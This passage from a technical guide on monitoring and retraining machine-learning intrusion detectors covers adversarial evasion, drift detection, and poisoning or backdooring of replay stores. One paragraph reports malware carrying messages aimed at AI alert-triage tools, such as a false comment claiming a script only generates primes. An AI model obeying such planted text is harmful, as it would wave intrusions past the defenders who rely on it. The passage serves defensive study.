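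Checking is also harder in practice than in the example. An evasive flow record is designed to look harmless, so the analyst often needs the server's logs or a look at the laptop to tell whether it is malicious. At five minutes each, 200 checks take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for two people.

Ndichu and Ozawa divide the budget differently in a system that screens alerts, giving half of the checks to items nearest the threshold and half to those with the highest scores. They tried several other ways of choosing which items to label, but none was best at all three of catching important alerts, limiting false ones and keeping the original model's detections. Their simulation also provided correct labels immediately, which no security team can expect.

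### When the attacker avoids the uncertain region

Monitoring margin density relies on the attacker stopping just past the boundary. Anyone who can test the detector, or who has a good surrogate model, can go further. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argued that the drift such attackers cause is special because only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the model in use, and its purpose is to defeat that model. In their simulations, the attacker probes the classifier, trains a surrogate on the answers, and keeps only the attacks that the surrogate classifies as benign with high confidence.

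Their remedy is to hide part of the defender's knowledge from the attacker. The defender ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to two models, so that both get useful ones. One model makes all the decisions, while the other is kept hidden and used only for comparison.

They illustrate the reason with two features that are both 1 for harmless inputs and both 0 for malicious ones. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who probes it long enough learns to send (1, 1), which no model can tell apart from harmless traffic. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker learns that the first must be 1 but nothing about the second. An attack at (1, 0) then passes the visible model, but the hidden model, which uses the second feature, classifies it as malicious.

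The alarm is built like MD3. The signal for each input is 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree. The defender tracks a moving average of this signal and suspects an attack when the average leaves its normal range. People then label a batch of recent inputs, and the defender uses the labels to confirm the attack and retrain both models.

The table gives accuracy over a stream of 20,000 inputs in which an attack began halfway through.

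| Data | No monitoring | Margin density | Hidden model | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements, human or bot | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits, 0 or 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Margin density never raised an alarm, so it did no better than leaving the model alone. The hidden model led to an alarm every time and needed labels for 2.5% of the inputs. When the attacker returned five times, adapting to the new model each time, the share of inputs that needed labels rose to 5%.

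None of these streams contained network traffic, and half of each was malicious. The attacker also saw the outcome of every probe. An outsider attacking an intrusion detector usually can't, so the hidden model is less necessary there, but it may still be useful because an intruder who guesses which features matter is unlikely to disguise all of them equally well. Hiding features also lowers accuracy somewhat. When the NSL-KDD features were divided between two models, the weaker one was 97.1% accurate, compared with 98.1% for a single model that used all of them.

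Two models can also be wrong together. Verkerken and colleagues' altered password-guessing attack changed many features at once, so two models trained only on the old version, each using a different half of the features, might both classify the new one as harmless. Different types of model can disagree too. In the same study, only the support vector machine detected any of the altered flows on the real network, so a team running it beside a decision tree would have had disagreements to investigate.

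Analysts can also use disagreement between the models to choose which inputs to label. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, 5% of the stream was malicious and the defender could label only 25 inputs after an alarm. When these were chosen at random, 4% of them were malicious. When up to half of them came from the inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% were malicious.

The gain would be smaller on the invented network. Suppose a second model flags 1% of the unalerted flows, about 10,000 a day, and these include 20 of the 40 evasive flows that score far below the threshold. With 200 checks a day, analysts would find an evasive flow every two and a half days. This is slower than searching near the threshold, but it reaches flows that the other search would never find.

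### Distance from familiar traffic

Another approach looks for flows that are unlike anything in the reference period, whatever their score. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* presents a system of this kind called DriftXpert, which needs no labels to detect drift. Its classifier is a neural network that first converts a flow's features into an internal representation, a shorter list of numbers, and then makes its decision from that. DriftXpert groups the representations of past traffic into clusters and measures how far each flow is from the centre of its cluster. A flow is an outlier if its distance exceeds

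limit = average distance in past traffic + *α* × standard deviation of those distances

For each cluster, the system then compares recent traffic with past traffic:

outlier ratio = share of recent flows that are outliers / share of past flows that are outliers

A ratio of 1 means no change, and the operator decides how far above 1 counts as drift. The check runs at intervals on a fixed window of traffic. It needs only the cluster centres and a few statistics from past traffic, so it suits organisations that can't store traffic for privacy reasons.

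The researchers tested DriftXpert on traffic from a large company's external network over several months in early 2026. In the cluster that had changed most, 18.7% of recent flows were outliers (1,926 of 10,326), compared with 0.9% of earlier ones (39 of 4,265), a ratio of 20.4. They set *α* to 3.5, the value at which the ratio peaked, which favours a high figure.

Clusters help detect rare attacks for the same reason that testing one server at a time does. If 40 evasive flows are all outliers in a cluster of 10,000 flows that normally has 100 outliers, the ratio of outliers to their normal number rises to about 1.4, an increase four times the random variation in the count. But if the evasive flows lie among the harmless ones, the ratio doesn't change.

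DriftXpert is worse at identifying individual drifted flows. Its macro-precision, the average of its precision for the drifted and unchanged labels, was 82% when the whole distribution had shifted but 50% when only part of the traffic had drifted. In the second case nearly all the flows were unchanged, so precision for the unchanged label must have been close to 100%. Precision for the drifted label was therefore close to zero, and almost every flow DriftXpert flagged was a false alarm. The paper attributes the result to this imbalance, which is a fair explanation, but an operator's traffic will be imbalanced too.

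The paper also proposes to save labelling effort by having people examine only the drifted flows. In the company's second month, 1,357 of the 42,875 sampled flows had drifted, or 3.2%. At that rate, the invented network would have 32,000 drifted flows a day, and a team that can check 200 flows a day would need 160 days to examine one day's drifted flows.

DriftXpert's threat model explicitly excludes drift caused by an adversary, although it lists attackers who imitate harmless changes among the threats it covers. The experiments include no attacker who tries to evade the drift check. The results are therefore evidence that DriftXpert can detect new services and new kinds of attack, but not that it can detect an intruder who takes care to avoid the check.

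### Repetition from one source

A monitor that groups flows by machine can find patterns that a classifier that scores each flow separately cannot use. The infected laptop's connections may each score 0.66 and raise no alert, but 144 connections a day of nearly the same size to one address, about 600 seconds apart, are unusual. Software updates and mail programs also connect on a schedule, so the team needs a list of known services. The intruder can also vary the timing, though this makes contact slower or less reliable.

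Counting connections would also expose the altered password-guessing attack, since 2,400 short connections in an hour from one machine are far more than a user mistyping a password would normally make.

Failed evasion attempts leave traces. For example, an intruder who tries 20 random variations of an attack may set off 19 alerts. If the alerts then stop while the machine keeps contacting the same address, a variation may have worked, so the team shouldn't close the case. A useful rule is to examine all recent flows from any machine that raised several similar alerts, including flows that scored below the threshold.

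This signal is weak against an intruder who practiced on a private copy of the product or who spreads 40 flows a day over 20 machines. It is also less useful when an office shares one internet address and the monitor sits outside the office network, because the laptop's traffic is mixed with everyone else's.

### Evidence from outside the model

Some records don't depend on the classifier's features, so an attack on the classifier doesn't change them. For example, the SSH server records failed logins, and software on the laptop may record that an unknown program opened the connection. An intruder who takes over a machine can often delete its logs, so the machine should send them elsewhere as it writes them.

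A decoy is a machine, account or file that has no legitimate use, which greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If a decoy records five contacts a day and one of them is an intruder, 20% of its alarms are real, compared with 9% for the invented detector. The other four might come from a badly configured printer or the organisation's own network scans, and the team can exclude those once it has identified them. Decoys catch intruders who explore the network, but not those who already know which server to go to, or malware that contacts only its own server.

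Incident reports, from the organisation's own investigations or from outsiders such as the police or a supplier, often arrive weeks late. They are still valuable if the team has kept its flow records, because when a report names an intruder's server, the team can look up every connection to it, including the ones that raised no alert. A million records a day at about 200 bytes each take up 73 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

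The team can also use this evidence to estimate the detection rate, which it can't do from alerts alone. Suppose server logs and decoys reveal 50 malicious flows in a month, and the detector had raised alerts for 35 of them. The estimated detection rate is 70%, close to the true 71% in the example with 40 missed flows a day. The estimate assumes that the logs and decoys are as likely to reveal an evasive flow as any other malicious flow. If decoys mostly catch clumsy intruders whom the detector also catches, the estimate will be too high.

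### Alarms that mean nothing

Ordinary change often sets off drift alarms. In *REFINE*, Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026) distinguish abrupt drift, which happens at one moment; gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist for a while; incremental drift, which moves steadily; and recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns, often with the season. Recurring drift is the easiest to handle, because a team can avoid an alarm every weekend by comparing each day with the same day in previous weeks. Slow incremental drift is the hardest, because a reference period that keeps moving forward shifts with the data and hides the change, while a fixed one eventually leaves the alarm on permanently.

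They also point out that researchers have hardly any real labelled traffic with exact records of when drift occurred. Their framework avoids this problem by assembling streams from real traffic and inserting drift at known points. Published success rates for drift detectors therefore come largely from drift that researchers introduced, and an operator should expect more alarms, and less obvious ones, on a live network.

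Each alarm takes analysts' time. At 200 checks a day, the 2,500 labels that MD3 requested on NSL-KDD after each alarm would take twelve and a half working days. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* warns that people start to disregard a system that keeps calling on them unnecessarily, and that a system that reacts to every change is easier to manipulate. An intruder who can set off the drift alarm at will could use it to tire the analysts or to influence an automatic update.

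For these reasons, *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* recommends responding to a large and persistent shift by re-evaluating the model and doing controlled retraining, never by letting it learn automatically from unlabelled traffic. A sensible first step is to check whether the organisation changed something that day. If a new backup system, for example, explains the shift, the team can record it and go back to looking for intruders.

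### Attacks on the monitoring

A drift detector is often a machine-learning model too, and attackers can try to evade it. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using Windows and Android files instead of network traffic. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malicious file as harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the most unusual files, usually 500, that analysts would inspect. The simulated attacker knew only a tenth of the training data and prepared the attacks on surrogate models.

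The two drift detectors in the study responded differently. One measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class. Against it, changing a file more could make the whole attack less successful, because a heavily altered file fooled the classifier but was so unlike the known classes that the detector flagged it for analysts. The other measures distance to a decision boundary, so it can miss a file far out on the harmless side. A monitor that measures only distance from the boundary can miss the same evasive files as the classifier, so it is worth adding one that measures distance from familiar traffic.

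The Toronto analysts could also check a larger share of their data than is usual in network monitoring. Their 500 checks covered 8% of the month's Windows files, whereas 200 checks a day on the invented network cover 0.02% of the flows. An intruder on that network would find it much easier to avoid being checked.

Language models that sort alerts are vulnerable because they read text that an intruder may have written. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, examined 84 malware samples, collected up to July 2026, that contained messages to AI tools. The earliest example, a script from January 2025, had a comment describing it as only generating prime numbers, though it contained no code to do so. At least four other actors copied the comment word for word into their scripts. In tests, the most effective techniques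 swayed the model in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

A numeric flow record leaves little room for such messages, but an alert may come with domain names, file names, browser identification text or log entries, all of which an intruder can choose. Fetterman doesn't recommend removing the AI tools. A message has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it, and they should build the tools to treat everything inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. An alert that contains a message to an AI tool should go straight to a person, since harmless traffic rarely includes one.

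### Signals compared

The costs in the table assume that the organisation already collects flow records.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | New services, changed habits, large attacks | Rare evasive flows, and changes in what is malicious that leave the traffic looking the same | Little computation, but many false alarms |
| Alert counts and score distribution | A service whose alerts suddenly rise or stop | A few evasive flows, and attacks that never raised alerts | Very little |
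| Margin density | Widespread change that makes the classifier less certain | Rare evasive flows, and anything far from the threshold | Little computation, and a batch of labels for each alarm |
| Hand checks near the threshold | Attacks that have only just passed | Attacks with very low scores | Hours of analysts' time every day |
| Random hand checks | Any kind of evasion, eventually | Most rare attacks, for months | As much time as checks near the threshold |
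| Disagreement between models | Attacks that disguise only some features, even with low scores | Attacks that look harmless to both models | A second model, possibly some accuracy, and time to check disagreements |
| Outlier ratio by cluster | Unfamiliar traffic, including small groups of flows | Evasive flows that resemble harmless ones | Regular computation, and time to explain each change |
| Repetition from one source | Scheduled contact, repeated guesses, trial and error | Slow attacks spread over many machines | Grouping and storing flows, and a list of known services |
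| Server and machine logs | Attacks that the logs record, whatever their flows look like | Machines that keep no logs or whose logs the intruder controls | Central storage, and work to match logs with flows |
| Decoys | Intruders exploring the network | Intruders who go straight to their target | Setting up and maintaining the decoys |
| Incident reports | Attacks that every other signal missed | Attacks that nobody has discovered | Little, but the information is often weeks old |

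## Updating the model

Monitoring can show that an attack is getting through, but the detector will keep missing it until the team changes the threshold or the model. The team has to choose when to update, how much of the detector to change, which flows to label, and whether to train on evasive examples.

### How much to change

The smallest update changes only the threshold. The team resets it using recent harmless flows, the same way it set the original before deployment. This takes minutes and is easy to undo. It works when the model still scores attacks higher than harmless traffic but the scores as a whole have shifted, as probably happened to Canale's malware model in February 2020. A new threshold can't catch an attack that scores below much of the harmless traffic without flagging that traffic too.

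A larger update adjusts the model. Fine-tuning a neural network continues training from its current parameters for a few passes over new flows. In a tree ensemble, the team can add trees or replace old ones. The largest update trains a candidate model from scratch on a chosen mixture of old and new flows. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists further options, including groups of classifiers that combine old and new knowledge, and models that label new data themselves when people have labelled too little of it. Self-labelling is a poor answer to evasion, because a model that scores an evasive flow as harmless will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

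The two-feature detector from earlier shows how moving the threshold differs from changing the model. Its score is 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* − 1, and it raises an alert at 0 or above. Suppose the team retrains it on newly labelled flows and the score becomes

0.6*a* + 0.8*b* − 0.75

with the threshold still at 0. The table compares this update with a cheaper one that keeps the old model and lowers its threshold to −0.07.

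| Flow | *a* | *b* | Old score | Alert with the old model at −0.07? | Updated score | Alert with the updated model at 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack moved straight towards the old boundary | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| Attack altered with FGSM | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 | Yes | −0.01 | No |
| Attack run in a different way | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.22 | No | 0.15 | Yes |
| Attack far from the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.72 | No | −0.47 | No |
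| Harmless flow | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.10 | No | 0.03 | Yes (false alarm) |

The updated model gives *b* more weight than *a*, so the boundary has turned as well as moved. It catches the first attack but misses the second by 0.01, although both only narrowly evaded the old model. The old model with the lower threshold catches both without a false alarm. To catch the third attack, the old model would need a threshold of −0.22, which would also flag the harmless flow. The updated model catches the third attack but also flags that flow.

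Neither update catches the attack at (0.2, 0.2). The harmless flow has higher values of both features, so any linear score with positive weights that flags this attack also flags the harmless flow. A more flexible model could separate them, but only if someone found and labelled attacks like this one.

### On a schedule or on a signal

A team can retrain at fixed intervals, as Canale did monthly with malware, or wait until a monitor signals drift. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* compared several policies on traffic streams assembled from three public datasets. Each stream had 100 windows of 128 flows, half of them malicious. Over the first 80 windows, the traffic gradually changed from one pattern of harmless and malicious flows to another.

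One policy compared recent inputs with a reference period, retrained the model after three alarms in a row, and always deployed the new model. It needed no labels to raise an alarm, but each retraining used 4,000 labelled flows. Two other policies acted only when the model's errors increased, which they checked by running the standard drift detectors DDM and ADWIN on eight labelled flows from each window. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless flows classified correctly.

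| Policy | CIC-IDS2017, port scans | UNSW-NB15, reconnaissance | ToN-IoT, scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 86.0% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| Retrain when the inputs change | +9.4 points | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Retrain when DDM sees more errors | +8.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Retrain when ADWIN sees more errors | +0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers used the default settings for DDM and ADWIN and caution that the results describe those settings, not the methods in general. Eight labels per window also provide very little evidence of a gradual change. The error-based policies would be harder to use on a real network, because eight randomly chosen flows would almost never include an attack.

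When the traffic did not change, retraining at random moments made almost no difference, at most 0.25 points. In all 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always using the retrained model did at least as well overall as never updating. This does not rule out harm in other deployments.

The gains also depended on the number of labels. In a stricter version of the test, where identical flows could not appear in both the training and the test data, balanced accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 points lower with 1,024 labelled flows per retraining than with 4,000. A team that can check 200 flows a day would need 20 days to label 4,000. Half of those must be malicious, and the invented network, which has 100 malicious flows a day, would also take 20 days to produce 2,000, even if analysts found every one.

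Retraining only on a drift signal is a weak defense against evasion, because the 40 evasive flows a day on the invented network are too few to trigger the signal. The model could stay the same for months while the intruder learned about it. A sensible policy is to retrain on a regular schedule and also as soon as the team confirms a variant that the detector misses.

### Old traffic and new traffic

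The team also has to decide how much old traffic to keep in the training data. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) studied a classifier for a system that collects security events from an organisation's machines. Its F1 score was 0.905 on known attacks and fell to 0.465 when three new types of attack appeared. The researchers then retrained it with labels from analysts and tested it on old and new attacks together. It scored 0.596 without retraining, 0.695 after retraining on the new events alone, and 0.811 after retraining on both old and new events.

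Fine-tuning on new traffic alone can also make a detector miss older attacks, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In one test in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, a neural network trained on older traffic detected 40% of the attacks in newer traffic. Fine-tuning raised this to 98%, but the fine-tuned network detected only 10% of the older attacks.

Old data does not always help, however. The streams in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* moved away from their original pattern and did not return to it. Filling half of each training set with old flows lowered the gains from 9.4, 4.1 and 2.5 points to 8.6, 2.0 and 1.3. The right share of old data therefore depends on whether the old attacks still occur. An intruder can always go back to an old attack, so its absence from last month's alerts is not enough reason to drop it from the training data.

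### Daily retraining and stale attacks

Updating could also protect a detector if the model changes between the time an attacker calculates an evasive change and the time they use it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset divided into days. Their three detectors were a neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional neural network, and a linear support vector machine (SVM). They retrained each one every day on a random sample from all the days so far, with no evasive examples in the training data.

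elShehaby and Matrawy simulated an attacker with complete knowledge of the model on one day, day *n*. The attacker used that model's gradients to alter flows with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated small steps as PGD does. The attacks targeted the day *n* model and the retrained models of the next two days, always using the gradients from day *n*.

Before the attacks, each detector caught every malicious flow in the test set, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. The next table shows the results after the attacks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

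| Model | Attack | Detection: current gradients | Detection: one day old | Detection: two days old | False alarms: current gradients | False alarms: one day old | False alarms: two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | FGSM | 51.3% | 88.0% | 89.6% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |
| Neural network | PGD | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |
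| Linear SVM | All three | 0% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | FGSM | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Convolutional network | BIM | 93.9% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 56% | 11% | 3% |

BIM's results against the neural network were within 0.2 points of PGD's. The neural network's published detection rate of 89.6% for FGSM on the second day is probably a misprint, because the F1 score beside it implies about 94%.

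Retraining the neural network and the SVM once undid most or all of the damage, although neither had trained on any evasive flows. This is the best evidence that changing the model can defeat an attack prepared in advance, but it comes with several reservations.

Few attacks evaded the convolutional network, which still detected 92% to 99.5% of them when the attacker had current gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, harmless flows included, and most of this network's lost accuracy came from misclassifying harmless flows as malicious. An intruder can't alter everyone else's traffic and would gain little from the false alarms. The SVM's 15% accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms on 70% of the harmless flows. The recovery in detection is therefore the relevant result for a defender worried about evasion, and only two of the three models had much detection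 to recover.

The attacker also never looked at the model again. Retraining did not make the new boundary harder to cross, so an attacker with gradients from the retrained model would probably have halved the neural network's detection rate on the second day as well. Retraining forces the attacker to learn the model again. That is hard for an outsider with little information about the model, but easy for a customer who receives each update of a commercial product or an insider who can read the model's files.

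elShehaby and Matrawy chose the strongest attacker and the simplest kind of updating on purpose. They reasoned that if daily retraining helps against an attacker with full knowledge, it should help even more against weaker ones. This doesn't follow, because retraining works by making knowledge out of date. An attacker who makes blind changes has no knowledge to lose, as they accept themselves. Verkerken and colleagues' intruder, who simply ran the password-guessing tool with another setting, wouldn't have been troubled by a boundary that shifted slightly overnight either.

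They also suggest that a carefully calculated change becomes comparable to random noise if the boundary keeps moving, but the two-feature example shows why that is too strong. The attacker reached (1.0, 0.25) by moving the attack a distance of 1.25 straight towards the old boundary, and the updated model catches it. If the attacker had moved 1.35 in the same direction, to (0.92, 0.19), the attack would have scored −0.15 on the old model and −0.05 on the new one. This 8% larger change would have evaded both models because their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The experiment had no control with random changes, so it can't show whether outdated PGD changes work better than random ones. But 10% to 14% of malicious flows altered with day-old or two-day-old PGD still got past the neural network, which had missed none of the unaltered ones.

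The SVM's perfect recovery is a little suspicious for the same reason. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a small turn in the boundary would have left the old attack nearly as effective. The model must have changed a great deal in one day to go from 0% to 100%. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains different kinds of attack on different days, so each day's retraining probably changed the models more than an ordinary day of office traffic would.

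The test covered three days and two retrainings. Between the first and second retraining, the neural network's detection rate for the PGD attack fell from 89.6% to 86.1%, so protection did not improve steadily over time. The attacks also edited the features directly.

### When the attacker keeps up

That experiment did not include an attacker who adapts after each update. *NetGuise* (2026), a study of traffic disguised to get past censors' classifiers, tested this case over four rounds of updates. In each round, the defender retrained the classifier on correctly labelled examples of the latest disguised traffic, and the attacker then adapted. The share of disguised flows that the classifier mistook for the kind of traffic they imitated fell from about 82% to 43.5%.

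Each retraining achieved less than the last. The first cut the attacker's success by 19.6 points and the fourth by only 3.3. The researchers warn that catching the remaining flows would require a tighter boundary, which could raise more false alarms on legitimate traffic. The attacker had an unrealistic advantage in these tests, because the disguise could take account of packets that the sender had not yet sent. The defender had one too, because an operator would seldom have so many labelled examples of the latest evasion.

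The defender in that study retrained on evasive traffic, while elShehaby and Matrawy's detectors did not. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for detectors that update continuously. It used five online learners, which learn from one record at a time, on a public dataset of traffic from connected devices.

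Each learner came in two versions. The ordinary version learned only from the stream as it arrived. The adversarially trained version learned from each record, searched for an altered copy that the current model would get wrong, and then learned from that copy with the correct label. The models were later frozen and attacked by an attacker who could submit any input and see the model's answer, but not its parameters.

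The results cover both versions of two learners, leveraging bagging and streaming random patches. Leveraging bagging gives each tree a different random selection of records. Streaming random patches does the same and also varies the features each tree gets.

| Learner | Training | Accuracy on unaltered records | Accuracy on altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging | Stream only | 99.6% | 83.4% |
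| Leveraging bagging | Stream and altered copies | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming random patches | Stream only | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming random patches | Stream and altered copies | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The other three learners, trained on altered copies, kept between 93.3% and 96.3% accuracy under attack.

Continuous learning did not make the ordinary models hard to evade. The leveraging bagging model lost 16 points to an attacker who could query its latest version. This fits elShehaby and Matrawy's results, in which retraining helped only because the attacker's knowledge was out of date. Against an attacker with current knowledge, the improvement came from training on evasive examples.

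The size of that difference is doubtful, though. The attack changed one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and kept a change only if it alone made the model give a wrong answer, so it missed changes that work only in combination. Accuracy was the same whether the attacker could change a tenth of the features or all of them, which the researchers rightly attribute to the limited search and not to proven robustness. They also tested the models on their training records, using the same attack that had produced the altered copies. No one checked whether real traffic could produce the altered records.

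Training on altered copies also made both learners less accurate on the ordinary stream while they were learning, and their accuracy less steady, which the table does not show. One drift detector raised fewer alarms for the adversarially trained versions, so an operator who looked only at the number of alarms would have preferred the less accurate model. The researchers warn against reading the fewer alarms as better adaptation.

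elShehaby and Matrawy also describe adaptive continuous adversarial training, developed by their own group, which adds newly detected evasive examples to the training data as the detector runs. The limit lies in the word "detected", since an evasive flow that nobody notices can't become a training example. In practice, the team can add evasive flows that it found through server logs, decoys or hand checks, which show what intruders actually do, to the attack variants from its own test network.

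### Which flows to label

All of these updates need labelled flows. A natural plan is to label the flows that a drift detector flags, since these show what has changed. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) tested this plan in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*. They trained a random forest on traffic from the last three months of 2021 to recognise 21 types of household device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from flow records. They then tested it on each week of 2022 and 2023, retraining it after every week on all the flows labelled so far.

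Their drift detector learned the usual range of each feature for each device, and flagged a flow if any feature was outside its range for the device the classifier had named. Over the two years, the classifier's average F1 score across device types was 0.917 when people labelled only the flagged flows, and 0.965 when they instead labelled a uniformly random sample each week, with as many flows as the detector would have flagged.

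In the week beginning July 30, 2022, one smart speaker's traffic changed, and the F1 score for that device fell from 0.938 to 0.446. The detector flagged flows from only one part of the new pattern, so retraining on them helped little, and the score was 0.389 a week later. A random sample covered the new pattern much more evenly.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the detector also learned from the labelled flows and had almost four times as many of them with random sampling. When it learned only from flows it had flagged, it flagged fewer and fewer, and people labelled 2.7% of the traffic in all. With random sampling it kept flagging more, and people labelled 10.2%. Some of the improvement must come from the extra labels.

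A second test limited labelling to 0.1% of each week's traffic, or about 33 flows. Random sampling scored 0.897, while labelling the flows on which the classifier was least confident scored 0.885. Random sampling still did better, but by about one point instead of five. Both methods reached these scores with about 33 labels a week, whereas labelling everything would have taken about 33,000.

Azizi and colleagues found a better use for the drift detector, which was to decide how many flows to label. They set each week's rate as

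rate = *C* × flagged flows this week / most flagged flows in any week so far

where *C* is the maximum rate, here 0.1%. People then labelled a random sample at that rate. This scored 0.893 with 17% fewer labels than sampling at the maximum rate every week, a difference of less than half a point. Using the classifier's confidence in the same way did equally well with slightly more labels. The traffic came from a single laboratory, and all of it was on the port that encrypted web connections use.

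The finding applies only partly to intrusion detection. Every flow in that study came from one of 21 known devices, so a random sample included most of them. On the invented network, 200 random checks a day would find an evasive flow only about once in 125 days. Random sampling works well for keeping the model current on harmless traffic, but the team still needs targeted checks, such as checks of flows near the threshold, to find attacks.

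Mixing the two kinds of sample creates a further problem. Suppose analysts check 150 of the 5,000 unalerted flows nearest the threshold and 50 of the 995,000 others. Three-quarters of the new labels then describe half a percent of the traffic, and a model trained on them will have a distorted view of what is common. The usual correction gives each labelled flow a weight in training:

weight = flows in the group / flows checked in the group

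Each flow checked near the threshold represents about 33 flows, and each of the others represents 19,900. Weighting the checked flows by these numbers matters most for harmless flows, because the team usually has to give attacks extra weight anyway. Attacks are so rare that the model could otherwise reach almost perfect accuracy by labeling everything harmless. With only 50 flows checked in the larger group, a single unusual one would have a very large influence on the new model. It is therefore better to collect several weeks of random checks before relying on the weights.

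## Keeping updates from making things worse

On the invented network, a single flow from the random checks can carry a training weight of 19,900, about 2% of the total. If an intruder sent that flow and an analyst took it for harmless, the next model would learn to let similar traffic through. Updates can also do harm without an intruder. The new model may forget old attacks or miss particular attacks that the old one caught, even though it does better on average. The team may also misjudge the candidate model, the retrained version waiting to replace the current one, by comparing the two unfairly.

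### Poisoning through the update channel

When a detector learns from live traffic, some of an intruder's traffic may enter the training data with the wrong label or slowly shift what the detector classifies as normal.

Suppose a detector raises an alert when a machine uploads more in a day than 1.5 times its daily average for the previous month. The machine normally uploads 100 megabytes a day, so the limit is 150. If an intruder keeps the daily total at 140 for a month, there is no alert, and the next month's limit rises to 210. If the intruder continues to increase the total by 40% each month, the machine uploads over 1,000 megabytes a day by the seventh month without an alert.

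The detector misses this because it compares each month only with the one before. The remedy is to compare against a fixed reference. For example, if someone had to explain any limit that exceeded twice its original value, the team would investigate this machine in the fourth month.

A supervised detector has the same weakness if it trains on its own labels. The laptop's connections, which score 0.66, would add 144 wrongly labelled examples a day to the training data.

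Correct labels do not remove the risk entirely. Yang and colleagues, who attacked drift detectors for malware, also simulated an attacker who adds a hidden pattern to harmless files and submits them, correctly labelled, so that the retrained model will treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless.

Detectors that learn continually often use replay, which mixes some stored, labelled flows from the past into every update. Replay keeps old attacks in the training data, but anyone who corrupts the store affects every later model. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, from August 2026, measured the effect of such corruption on CIC-IDS2017, using a simulated attacker who could write to the store but had no access to the model. The detector learned in four stages, and after each stage the attacker gave every stored flow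 a wrong label.

Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% when the attacker changed every label in the store. The store held 1% of each traffic type's training flows, and one ten times larger made no difference. The same model scored 0.52% with no store. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage of this test, so without a working store the model forgot nearly everything. A live detector gets fresh harmless traffic in every update and might not collapse so completely, but the experiment did not cover that case.

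Such a collapse is easy to notice, but a backdoor is harder to find because it affects only inputs that contain a pattern chosen by the attacker. The same researchers put a timing pattern into some stored flows and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in six of nine measurements at least 95% of the targeted attack flows passed as harmless when they carried the pattern. The other three came out above 100%, an impossible result that the researchers traced to their way of counting. The average F1 score across traffic types was a better warning than accuracy, since it fell from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest store.

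The paper recommends protecting the store against changes, auditing its contents and rechecking its labels from time to time. A team can also save a checksum, a short code computed from the data, with each approved version of the store. If the checksum no longer matches, the data has changed. A checksum does not help if the bad flows were already there when the team approved the store, so the team also needs to limit how much any one machine can contribute.

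### Forgetting, and what replay can do about it

Replay works well when nobody has tampered with the store. In another version of the experiment, harmless traffic appeared in all four stages, as it would on a live network. The table shows the results after the last stage.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average F1 across traffic types |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each stage alone | 77.1% | 0.354 |
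| Replay, storing 1% of each type | 99.8% | 0.964 |
| Replay, storing 10% of each type | 99.9% | 0.996 |

Harmless flows made up 76.6% of the test set, so a detector that never raised an alert would have scored only slightly below 77.1%.

These results come from one benchmark and only four stages. The researchers doubt that a store with a fixed amount of space for each attack could keep up indefinitely. Rare attacks are also a problem, because one percent of the 3,538 training flows for SSH password guessing is about 35 flows, and Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software, had only seven training flows. A team should keep every confirmed example of a rare attack.

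Stored labels can also go out of date. If an intruder starts using a remote-access program that the company's technicians used, its stored flows are still labeled harmless, and replaying them at every update will retrain the detector on the outdated label. Examples labeled harmless should therefore expire or be rechecked, while confirmed attacks can stay.

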